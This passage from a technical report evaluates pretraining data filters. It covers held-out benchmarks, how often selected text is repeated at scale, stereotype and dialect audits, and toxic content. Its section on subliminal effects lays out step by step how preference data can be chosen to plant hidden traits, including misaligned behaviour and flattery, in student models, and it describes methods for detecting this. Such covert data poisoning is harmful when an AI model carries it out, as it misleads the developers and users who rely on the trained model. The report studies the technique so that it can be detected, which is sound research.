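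1. List every test that has influenced a decision, including the choice of panel, classifier, retention rate and training length. None of these tests counts as held out, even if it isn't a target benchmark.
2. Choose held-out tests by ability. Include last-word prediction (LAMBADA), physical common sense (PIQA), everyday continuations (HellaSwag), arithmetic and logic, code, reading comprehension and factual questions, except for any on the first list. For a skill whose usual test is on that list, find a different test.
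3. Aim for about 20 held-out tests, with at least two for each ability. This number is a judgement. Apple's gains from variety appeared only beyond five benchmarks, and among the four untargeted tests that Kim and colleagues used, one was at chance and another was very noisy.
4. Drop any test on which the random baseline is near chance, or measure the loss on correct answers instead.
5. Train models on the filter's selection, on random text and on DCLM's selection, with three seeds each, and rank the three methods separately on the target tests and on the held-out tests.
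6. If the filter's target can be changed, build a second version aimed at some of the held-out tests and check whether it harms the original ones.

The choice of tests in the second step matters because some benchmarks respond to almost any filter. On ARC Easy, a model trained on unfiltered text needed about ten times as much compute to match one trained on text chosen by DCLM's classifier, but on PIQA the classifier saved no compute. BETR aimed at the 39 tests needed about twice as much compute as unfiltered training to reach the same PIQA score. Scores on PIQA and HellaSwag seem to depend on ordinary web text that these filters discard. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, models trained on C4 beat models trained on DCLM or FineWeb-Edu on both tests, although developers usually regard C4 as the poorer dataset.

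LAMBADA is useful for a similar reason. Kim and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models on 8.5 billion tokens from each dataset. In one set of runs, perplexity on LAMBADA (lower is better) was 28.5 with DCLM, 44.5 with C4 and 79.6 with FineWeb-Edu. Yet the FineWeb-Edu model, which was trained on educational pages, was the best of the three on ARC Easy.

Similar names or highly correlated scores are weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing. Wu and colleagues compared 89 benchmarks across 32 models and found high correlations between almost all of them, partly because the benchmarks share question formats. For each benchmark, they then identified the tokens whose perplexity best predicts a model's score, and compared these sets of tokens. The sets for knowledge and reasoning tests overlapped a great deal. Coding overlapped least with other abilities, and tests of culture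 and the humanities overlapped little with each other. A coding test and a few culture tests should therefore add more to a held-out set than another reasoning test.

In the fifth step, the developer should look for a rank reversal, in which the filter comes first on the target tests but falls behind DCLM, or even random selection, on the held-out ones. In DCLM's pool, BETR aimed at the core ten went from 1.7 points ahead of DCLM's classifier to 2.1 points behind it. Falling behind DCLM means that the gain is specialised, which may be acceptable for a model with one purpose, but falling behind random selection means that the filter is removing text the model needs. The developer should treat either result as real only if the gap is at least twice its standard deviation across seeds.

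Developers should report scores for each ability as well as the average, since small gains elsewhere offset the loss on symbolic problems in DCLM's pool. If a developer changes the filter after seeing these results, the held-out tests become targets too. A developer can guard against this by leaving a few tests of different abilities unused until release, as the Olmo 3 team did.

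## Testing whether the gain survives larger models and longer training

Developers tune filters on small models and then use them for large ones. The largest model that Shum and colleagues trained on text selected by PreSelect had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Researchers estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10²¹ operations for that run. The preregistered tests of perplexity correlations used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, or about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to an estimate that Mohri and colleagues cite.

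A strict filter can be harmful in a large training run for either of two reasons. The run uses more tokens than a small one, so it may run out of selected text and have to repeat it. A larger model also has more capacity, so it may learn from text that would only distract a small one.

### How often a model repeats the selected text

The number of passes that a model makes over the selected text is

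passes = training tokens / (retention rate × tokens in the pool).

The DCLM team's cleaned pool holds more than 20 trillion tokens, so a filter that keeps 10 per cent leaves about 2 trillion. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC holds 6.3 trillion, so the same filter leaves 630 billion. The table gives the number of passes over the filtered data needed for three training lengths.

| Training tokens | 10% of 20 trillion | 30% of 20 trillion | 10% of 6.3 trillion | 30% of 6.3 trillion |
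|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion (PreSelect's largest run) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1.4 trillion (BETR's longest runs) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 15 trillion (a production model) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 24 | 8 |

The last row could be a model with 150 billion parameters trained on 100 tokens per parameter. The small run in the first row uses a twentieth of the text selected from the larger pool, so it would not reveal that larger runs have to repeat text. To limit the production model to four passes over the selected text, the filter would have to keep at least 19 per cent of the larger pool or 60 per cent of the smaller one.

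### What repetition costs

Four passes over the training data is a common rule of thumb. Mohri and colleagues report that Muennighoff and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that a few passes over a fixed text can lower loss nearly as much as training on the same number of fresh tokens.

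Too many passes over the training data can raise the loss, because the model memorises the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fitted hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes, and found that larger models overfit faster. Earlier scaling laws allowed for diminishing returns from repetition but not for harm, so the paper adds a penalty that grows with the number of passes.

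The best number of passes over the data for a small model can be wrong for a large one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, repeated a 100-million-token collection and mixed in general web text, which made up a fifth of each training run. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, 16 passes gave a lower loss than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters, but a higher loss for models with 80 million and 520 million. At 520 million parameters, the difference was more than 0.5 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and 8 passes took half as many tokens. On biomedical papers and court decisions, using the best count for 80 million parameters at 520 million raised the loss by 0.85 and 2.49 nats, respectively.

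These collections were tiny relative to the models. The largest model had about 0.2 distinct tokens per parameter, whereas the 150-billion-parameter model above would have about 13. The trend also depends on the experiment's design. Wang and Kanamori cite a concurrent study that fixed the number of training tokens per parameter and found that larger models did best with slightly more repetition.

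Better training methods can get more out of the selected text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combined strong weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, with random masking of tokens. In models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it estimated that masking helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. If that held for larger models, 2 trillion selected tokens with masking would work about as well as 2.6 trillion without it.

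### The best retention rate rises with compute

There are reasons besides repetition to loosen a filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a paper from Apple, uses scaling laws to find the best retention rate for BETR, its benchmark-matching filter. The researchers trained more than 500 models on 11 datasets, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion training tokens. For each dataset they fitted the loss on benchmark answers as a function of model size and training length, then converted the predicted loss to accuracy. They could then compare four retention rates (3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent) at any compute budget, using the best model size for that budget.

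On Nemotron-CC, it was best to keep the top 3 per cent of the data at 10²⁰ operations, about 10 per cent at 10²² and 30 per cent at 10²³. The researchers summarise this trend as F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where F is the percentage kept and C the number of operations. The best percentage rose more slowly on DCLM's pool, where F = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14.

| Operations | Best rate, Nemotron-CC formula | Best rate, DCLM pool formula |
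|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Over 100% | 33% |

The largest runs behind these fits used about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the last two rows are extrapolations. At the scale of the largest current runs, one formula implies keeping everything and the other discarding two-thirds of the pool. The researchers chose this kind of formula for its simplicity and note that another might fit better as the rate approaches 100 per cent. The direction of the trend is more reliable than any particular percentage.

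The shift appeared even when models saw each document only once, so repetition did not cause it. Model size seems to matter more than training length. When the researchers fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only lengthened training, the best rate moved from 3 to 10 per cent, but they found no move to 30 per cent below 10²⁴ operations. Their fits assume an unlimited supply of selected text, and a limited supply would favour even looser filters.

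Longer training also shrinks a filter's advantage. The next table shows each filter's gain over unfiltered text, in points on the ten core benchmarks, for 7-billion-parameter models. Each filter kept 10 per cent of the tokens.

| Pool and filter | 140 billion training tokens | 1.4 trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's pool, DCLM classifier | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| DCLM's pool, BETR aimed at the core ten | 6.3 | 3.2 |
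| Nemotron-CC, DCLM classifier | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, BETR aimed at the core ten | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Part of the drop in the filters' lead comes from MMLU, where the unfiltered model in DCLM's pool was near chance after the shorter run and scored 54.6 after the longer one. Without MMLU, the classifier's lead in that pool still fell from 2.7 points to 0.8. The filters remained ahead, but a developer who quoted the gain from the shorter run would overstate the gain after longer training.

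No one has published such fits for PreSelect. Because the ranking of models in its panel mostly follows their size, its selection might suit large models better than BETR's does. PreSelect's lead over random selection was similar at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which neither supports nor rules this out.

### When no filter wins

Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which a developer trains on raw Common Crawl. Since they could not train on all of it, they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions of it.

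| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| The full set of rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM's rules, duplicate removal and classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They repeated the text as often as necessary and tuned the weight decay. Across the whole study, the models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The main measure was the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a synthetic collection.

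With little compute, the raw sample was the worst of the six datasets. With 15 million parameters, it seemed unlikely ever to beat the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens. At 330 million parameters and above, it beat all five filters after enough steps, and larger models reached that point sooner. The best loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

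Because 14 million tokens may be too little text to test DCLM's filter fairly, the researchers also gave it 100 million, more than remained after applying the full set of rules. With a large enough model and enough training, the raw sample and the looser filters still beat it.

The team then added junk to the raw sample, either random strings built from 10,000 invented words or extra web pages with their words shuffled. The shuffled pages amounted to as much as eight times the size of the sample. Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the clean sample after about 11 billion tokens, except when the shuffled pages were eight times the size of the sample. Shuffled text still carries information, because words like "France" and "Paris" appear on the same page. The gap between models trained with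 random strings and those trained on the clean sample also narrowed as models grew, even though random strings carry no information.

The paper uses a simplified mathematical model to explain why size helps. A linear model of rank r has to learn several unrelated tasks, and its rank limits how many it can represent. Its lowest achievable error is the sum of the strengths of the tasks it can't represent, plus unavoidable noise. With tasks of strength 9, 4 and 1, a model of rank 3 learns all three, while a model of rank 1 learns only the strongest. If the strongest task is predicting spam, removing the spam lets the rank-1 model learn the task of strength 4 instead. The rank-3 model learns the other two tasks whether or not the spam is removed.

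Larger models can still learn false statements that look like true ones. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough of its training pages give the wrong answer. In a second simplified model, a filter helps with this problem only if it keeps a larger share of the correct pages than of the incorrect ones. Suppose 90 of 100 pages on a question are correct, and a filter keeps half of the correct pages and a tenth of the incorrect ones. The correct share rises from 90 to about 98 per cent. A filter that discards the same share of each leaves the correct share unchanged, and a very strict filter may remove nearly all the pages that answer the question. The team had a language model judge web pages on four MMLU subjects, and pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one, so a filter has little to correct in raw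 web text on such subjects.

### The projected crossover near 10³⁰ operations

To test whether the result would hold for all of Common Crawl, the researchers varied the sample from 670 million to 10 billion tokens and compared raw text with text filtered by the full set of rules. For a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text needed about one pass to beat filtered text at 670 million tokens, three at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, raw text won on the smallest sample but never on the largest. Larger models needed far fewer passes.

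They then extended the trend to the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's raw pool, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool. Under both assumptions, the estimated crossover is near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs and ten times what one forecast projects for runs by 2030.

The agreement is only partly reassuring because the two assumptions imply very different models. At 10³⁰ operations, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for about 42 passes over the pool, and the second implies one with about 170 trillion parameters. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and the full pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample.

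The study is also only indirect evidence about PreSelect, because it included no filter that compares models. Its projection covers only the rules, which a developer would normally apply before PreSelect. It mainly measured loss, and a filter can raise benchmark scores while worsening loss on ordinary text. Small samples also contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to remain important while compute is the bottleneck, as it has been in every run so far.

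### Whether small trials rank data correctly

A developer who cannot run large trials needs to know how often small ones lead to the right choice of data. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Some of the recipes used the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers at several retention rates. The paper measures decision accuracy, the share of recipe pairs that rank in the same order at a small size as at 1 billion parameters. PreSelect's score counts pairs in the same way, but compares models instead of recipes.

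Ranking recipes with 150-million-parameter models put about 80 per cent of the 300 recipe pairs in the correct order. Eight ways of extrapolating from several small model sizes did no better than ranking at one size. Performance trends often crossed, but noise made it hard to tell which crossovers were real.

How well small experiments predicted the results of larger ones depended on the benchmark. Ranking datasets correctly took very little compute on ARC Easy and much more on HellaSwag, while SocialIQA was hard to predict at any scale. This matters for PreSelect because much of its gain came from ARC Easy. For code, measuring the probability of correct answers instead of accuracy raised the share of correct decisions from near chance to 80 per cent. The same change did not help small models predict accuracy on mathematics.

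The training settings can also change the ranking. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) compared 23 data recipes and tuned the larger models' settings separately for each one, as a developer would. With standard learning rates, rankings from models of 70 to 125 million parameters correlated below 0.75 with the tuned rankings of a larger model. With learning rates of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, the correlation rose above 0.92. In one case, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of DCLM and a version of it with stricter duplicate removal.

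A single training step shows how this happens. The change in validation loss is approximately

−η × (alignment) + (η²/2) × (curvature),

where η is the learning rate, alignment measures how well training on the data pushes the model towards lower validation loss, and curvature measures the cost of overshooting. Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 4, and dataset B has 0.8 and 1. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0098 and B by about 0.0080. At η = 0.2, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14, so the order flips.

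With a tiny learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text. A developer who uses this method to compare filters should choose validation text that represents everything the model needs to learn. Wang and colleagues trained models of at most a billion parameters and used each model's training data only once, so their results don't show whether the method works for a large run that repeats its data.

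Some crossovers are large enough to predict. In one of the two domains it studied, *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) found that synthetic text beat quality-filtered web text at small compute budgets, but the web text kept improving performance as compute grew. The synthetic text was redundant, and beyond a certain scale giving it more weight hurt performance. The trend at smaller scales was enough to predict this crossover.

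### Adding variety to a quality score

Besides keeping more text, a filter can avoid redundancy by choosing documents that differ from one another. *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures variety using gradients, which describe how training on a document would change an existing small model. The score is roughly the number of distinct directions in which a set of documents would push the model. Ten identical documents score 1, and ten that push in completely unrelated directions score 10.

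They combined this score with FineWeb-Edu's quality score and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The table shows the gain over random selection, in points of average benchmark score.

| Selected for | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Variety alone | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Quality alone | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | +1.5 | +1.4 |

Selecting by quality alone did worse than random selection on FineWeb, and the combination was best on both datasets. The differences are small, and some may be due to chance.

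*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* gives another reason to keep training data varied. Its method favours documents with meanings that are rare in the text selected so far. Models with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens, averaged 48.9 on seven tests when this method kept 40 per cent of the pool, against 47.7 for random selection. DCLM's classifier kept too little code-related text from the same crawl, and models trained on its selection did worse on code.

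Neither paper tested larger models, so variety is a plausible but undemonstrated remedy for the problems of scale. Neither combined variety with a model-comparison score, but a developer could do so by replacing the quality score in *Spokes* with PreSelect's classifier output.

### Rehearsing a large run

A developer can reproduce a large run's data repetition in a small trial by shrinking the pool in proportion to the training budget. Suppose the final model will train on 15 trillion tokens from a pool of 20 trillion. A trial run of 30 billion tokens should then draw on a sample of 40 billion. A filter that keeps 10 per cent leaves 4 billion tokens, and the trial makes 7.5 passes over them, as the final run would over its own filtered data. The developer can compare this with keeping 30 per cent (2.5 passes) and with keeping the whole sample.

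For their 90-billion-token run, Shum and colleagues loosened the PreSelect filter and did not compare this with training three times on the tenth of the data that the strictest setting kept.

The trials should cover at least three model sizes, because repetition may hurt larger models more and loose filters may hurt them less. The developer should retune the learning rate and weight decay for each version of the data. If the best retention rate rises with model size, the final run should use a looser filter than the one that worked best in the largest trial. If the lead over random text shrinks as model size increases, the developer should expect a smaller gain from the final model than the trials showed.

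## Checking for bias and other effects that capability tests miss

A filter can pass every capability test and still change how a model describes women, how well it understands a dialect, or what it writes when a user asks for a story. Capability benchmarks rarely detect these changes because they mark answers right or wrong. The table lists five changes that a filter based on comparing models could plausibly cause. Each check uses random text from the same pool, or a model trained on that text, as its baseline.

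| Possible side effect | Check on the selected text | Check on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger social stereotypes | How often names of groups occur near stereotyped words | CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, by category, with several seeds |
| Lost dialects and cultures | Share of dialect or regional pages kept, divided by the share of all pages kept | Loss on dialect text; questions on local subjects |
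| Sexual or toxic content | Share of pages that two classifiers flag, with people reading a sample | Share of harmful continuations of ordinary openings |
| Dated knowledge | Retention rate by year of publication | Loss on news articles, by date |
| Traits passed on from the scoring models | Overlap with the selection that a different set of models makes | Answers to questions about preferences and values |

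The checks on the selected text need no training run, so a developer can do them first.

### Stereotypes across 25 data recipes

A November 2026 study by Yahia and colleagues shows how much the choice of data can change stereotype scores. They trained 25 models on 100 billion tokens each. A score of 50 means that a model has no overall preference for the stereotyped sentences, and a higher score means that it favours them. The table covers two of the corpora, Falcon+CC (a mixture of web text) and DCLM-Baseline (the finished DCLM dataset).

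| Corpus and filter | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC, no further filter | 56.05 | 61.68 |
| Falcon+CC, DCLM classifier's top 10% | 59.75 | 63.68 |
| DCLM-Baseline, no further filter | 59.15 | 61.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline, DCLM classifier's top 10% | 57.30 | 62.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu classifier's top 10% | 55.40 | 60.30 |
| DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu classifier's top 3% | 52.00 | 59.97 |

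Keeping the DCLM classifier's top 10 per cent raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.85 on DCLM-Baseline. This may be because DCLM-Baseline had already been through such a classifier, so a second pass changes the mixture differently. The same filter raised the StereoSet score on both corpora, by 2.00 and 1.00 points. Of two other versions of the classifier, each keeping 10 per cent of Falcon+CC, one raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.04 points and the other lowered it by 0.59.

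Chance could explain much of this. Across the ten seeds of the smaller model, a 410-million-parameter Pythia, the overall CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for the difference between two single runs. The rise of 3.70 is 2.2 of these larger standard deviations and the fall of 1.85 is 1.1. Among 25 recipes, a difference of 2.2 standard deviations would not be surprising. This comparison is approximate because the Pythia models differ from the other 25 in size, design and training text.

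The drop with FineWeb-Edu's classifier is less likely to be due to chance. Keeping only the 3 per cent of text that it ranked highest lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.15 points, about four standard deviations. All four recipes that applied this classifier to DCLM-Baseline scored lower than the unfiltered corpus, perhaps because educational pages contain fewer casual remarks about groups of people.

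A score near 50 doesn't prove a model is fair, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On average, the 25 models scored 74.7 on stereotypes about disability and 43.1 on those about sexual orientation. An untrained Pythia model, which has learned no stereotypes, scored 43.6 overall.

Small categories can be especially noisy. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.31 points for gender but 5.91 for physical appearance. The physical appearance scores all differ by multiples of 1/72, which implies that the category has only 72 sentence pairs. The 19.44-point spread between seeds is therefore a difference of 14 pairs.

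Developers can't rely on later training to undo a shift that a filter causes. In OLMo 2 1B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the stereotype scores rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable. Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, changed the scores slightly in some categories but did not change the overall pattern.

Yahia and colleagues think that models absorb stereotypes from words that often occur together. They measure this with pointwise mutual information:

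PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that both words occur together. Suppose a corpus has a billion sentences. "Italy" is in a million of them, "lazy" in 200,000 and "diligent" in 100,000. By chance, "Italy" would share 200 sentences with "lazy" and 100 with "diligent". If the real counts are 800 and 100, the PMI is 2 bits for "lazy" and 0 for "diligent", so the corpus favours the stereotype. Discarding nine-tenths of the text at random would leave both values about the same. A filter that mostly removed threads of jokes about Italians would lower the first.

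In tests, the model tended to show a stronger stereotyped preference on sentence pairs that had a stronger association in the training text. This is a correlation, but it gives developers a check they can run on selected data before training.

### Whose text a filter removes

In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite Gururangan and colleagues (2022) as evidence that developers' values shape how they define quality. Lucy and colleagues (2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on their websites to document what English pretraining filters do.

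A 2025 successor looked at dialect. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. They searched 12 open corpora for it with a classifier:

| Corpus | Share of documents classed as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama V2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
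| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter seems to have cut the share of African American Language in FineWeb about thirtyfold. Researchers also ran 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages from RedPajama V2, half classed as African American Language and half as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language pages.

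Two weaknesses in the method make the size of the effect uncertain. Native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of a sample of the C4 pages that the classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a filter should remove. The African American texts were also about a third shorter on average than the mainstream ones, and some filters respond to length.

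Keeping more of this text isn't enough if it misrepresents the people who speak the dialect. Annotators thought that 51 per cent of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Some of these came from advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

A filter like PreSelect may also remove dialect text, for two reasons. The social-media posts in the study were about one twenty-fifth as long as the web pages, and short texts give noisier losses, which makes a high PreSelect score less likely. PreSelect's classifier also counts the informal spelling "tho" against a document. A developer can test for this bias by running the classifier on pairs of texts that say the same thing in two dialects and comparing the scores.

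*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* found that a classifier trained only on Nordic languages ranked French documents much as a French classifier did, with a correlation of 0.88. The researchers could not tell whether it was recognising good writing or the formatting that its positive examples had in common. On Chinese text, their multilingual classifier raised the average score from 40.2 to 42.4, but the score on AGIEval's Chinese exam questions fell from 36.2 to 34.6. The fall is small and could be noise, but such falls are worth checking for because an average of translated benchmarks can rise while a model loses local knowledge.

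Filters that target harmful text can also remove mentions of particular groups. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. A list of sexual terms used to build C4 flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mention cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61.4 and 47.3 per cent. These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The other word list, which covers slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

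Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that the filters flagged, including a description of how to examine a wart that one classifier had flagged as toxic. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary text could be lower.

None of these audits covers a filter that compares models, but their method would be easy to apply to one because it needs only the filter and a set of labelled texts.

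### Sexual and toxic text

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested quality filters that favour documents resembling high-quality examples and found that most of the toxic content remained. PreSelect even raised the share of erotic fiction. A developer therefore can't treat a high quality score as a sign that a document is safe.

Stranisci and colleagues cite Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made unsafe output less common but lowered benchmark scores. A filter that raises the share of toxic text would therefore probably make unsafe output more common, although the size of the change would need measuring. Removing toxic text can also harm the people it should protect. Stranisci and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which filtering text by words linked to a group made a model worse for that group.

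One way to measure the effect is to give each model thousands of ordinary openings, such as the first sentence of a story or a product review, and count the harmful continuations. The count depends heavily on the judge. Stranisci and colleagues compared three guardrails, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two judges always agree. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 with one and 0.30 with the other. A developer should use at least two judges and have people read some of the cases where the judges disagree.

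### Knowledge of particular years

A model's loss on text from different years can show whether PreSelect's bias against words such as "COVID-19" leaves the model knowing less about 2020 and 2021. Suppose the PreSelect model beats the random baseline by 0.05 bits per character on news from 2015 to 2019 but by only 0.01 on news from 2020 and 2021. The filter would then have improved the model in general but reduced its knowledge of those two years. Factual questions about each year would show whether the difference affects the model's answers.

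### How selected data can pass on a trait

A filter that relies on models' probabilities might also pass on their habits or preferences. The best evidence that data selection can do this comes from logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, designed for that purpose. It works on preference data, which developers use in post-training. Each item has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred response more likely. The method has five steps:

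1. Write a system prompt, a standing instruction to a model, that describes the trait, such as "You really love owls."
2. Measure how much more probable a "teacher" model finds the preferred response than the rejected one, with the system prompt and without it.
3. Score each item by how much the system prompt widens that margin.
4. Keep the items with the highest scores.
5. Train a "student" model on them without the system prompt.

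For a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺, a rejected response r⁻ and a system prompt s, the score is

w = [log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

Suppose that without the system prompt, the log-probabilities of the two responses are −40 and −42, a margin of 2. With the prompt, they are −39.5 and −42.1, a margin of 2.6. The item's score is the difference, 0.6, even if neither response mentions an owl. According to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of course slides, the method also divides the score by the length of the response and discards negative scores.

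Depending on the system prompt, the students came to favour a particular animal, reply in a language absent from the selected data, or adopt a harmful persona. According to Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture about the work, the researchers removed examples directly related to the trait and tested the students without the system prompt. The effect also appeared when the student and the teacher were different models. The slides name OLMo 2 7B Instruct as the teacher and Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, as the source of the items.

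This happens because many tiny pushes add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that the log-probability of a response is roughly the product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and response. A trait is then a direction in the space of these vectors, and most training examples point very slightly towards or away from it. Suppose each selected example pushes the student 0.02 units towards loving owls and one unit either way along an unrelated direction. After 10,000 examples, the pushes towards owls total 200 units, while the unrelated ones mostly cancel and typically leave about 100.

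Transfer between different models matters for filters because the models that score the text are rarely the model that later trains on it. An earlier effect, subliminal learning, was more limited. Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, and a student model trained on the lists came to prefer owls too. But numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano did not affect a student based on Qwen2.5. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated logit-linear selection on Tulu 2.5 with two worrying traits, flattery of the user and misaligned behaviour, and both passed to different student models.

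### From preference pairs to pretraining filters

CoLoR-Filter uses a very similar calculation, but with fine-tuning in place of the system prompt. If the fine-tuning data also gave the model a political slant, documents that fit the slant would score slightly better. Rho-1 depends in the same way on its reference model, whose training data included text that GPT models generated.

Traits of the compared models probably affect PreSelect less. A trait could influence its rank-based score only if the trait grew stronger or weaker along the ranking of models. Even then, the fastText classifier would filter out any signal that doesn't show up in individual words or word pairs.

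Several other differences make it uncertain whether the effect occurs in pretraining. Aden-Ali and colleagues chose their examples to produce one trait, which a quality filter does not aim to do. They also warn that the method may work less well on ordinary fine-tuning data, which is often less varied than preference pairs. Their student models were already trained, whereas a model at the start of pretraining has no preferences to bring out. The experiments show that selection can pass on a trait, but not that existing pretraining filters do so.

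A test for traits passed from teacher to student has to cover more than the trait the teacher was given. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city and measured how much the student's probability of each possible answer rose. In 75.3 per cent of cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". Each teacher and student started from the same model, so the pattern may differ when they start from different models.

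Hu and colleagues offer a way to look for a trait without guessing it. Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

1. Find a "soft prompt", a string of numbers in place of words, that makes a model predict the dataset as well as possible.
2. Ask the model to put that prompt into words.
3. Build the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the dataset best.

On data from teacher models with a favourite animal, 18 of the 20 prompts that SALVE recovered named the animal. None of the prompts found by seven other prompt-search methods did. SALVE also recovered the traits hidden by logit-linear selection. A developer could check a pretraining filter by running SALVE on the selected text and on random text, then comparing the recovered prompts. This use is untested, and SALVE might only return something like "write like an encyclopedia", but an unexpected opinion or persona would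 be worth investigating.

### The smallest useful study of PreSelect

The developers' tests of PreSelect and perplexity correlations covered only capability benchmarks and loss, and none of the 25 recipes in the bias study used a filter that compares models. These experiments therefore do not show how such filters affect stereotypes, toxicity and safety.

A small study could begin to answer this with the nine models that a careful capability comparison already needs, three seeds each for random text, DCLM's selection and PreSelect's. Only the testing would be extra work. The models should have about a billion parameters and train on at least 30 billion tokens, because stereotypes take time to appear. The CrowS-Pairs score of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 43.6 before training to 53.7 after about 38 billion tokens and 55.9 after 300 billion.

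The researchers would then run five tests:

1. **Stereotypes.** Score the models on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. If seeds vary as much as in the Pythia models, the gap between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of 1.21 × √(2/3), or about 1 point, so the study could detect a shift of about 2 points in the overall CrowS-Pairs score. For physical appearance it could detect only a shift of about 10 points, and detecting 5 would take 12 seeds per method.
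2. **Harmful output.** Collect 10,000 continuations of ordinary openings from each model and have two guardrails judge them. If the random baseline produces 2 per cent harmful text, sampling error is only about 0.14 points, so a rise to 3 per cent would stand out unless the seeds differ widely.
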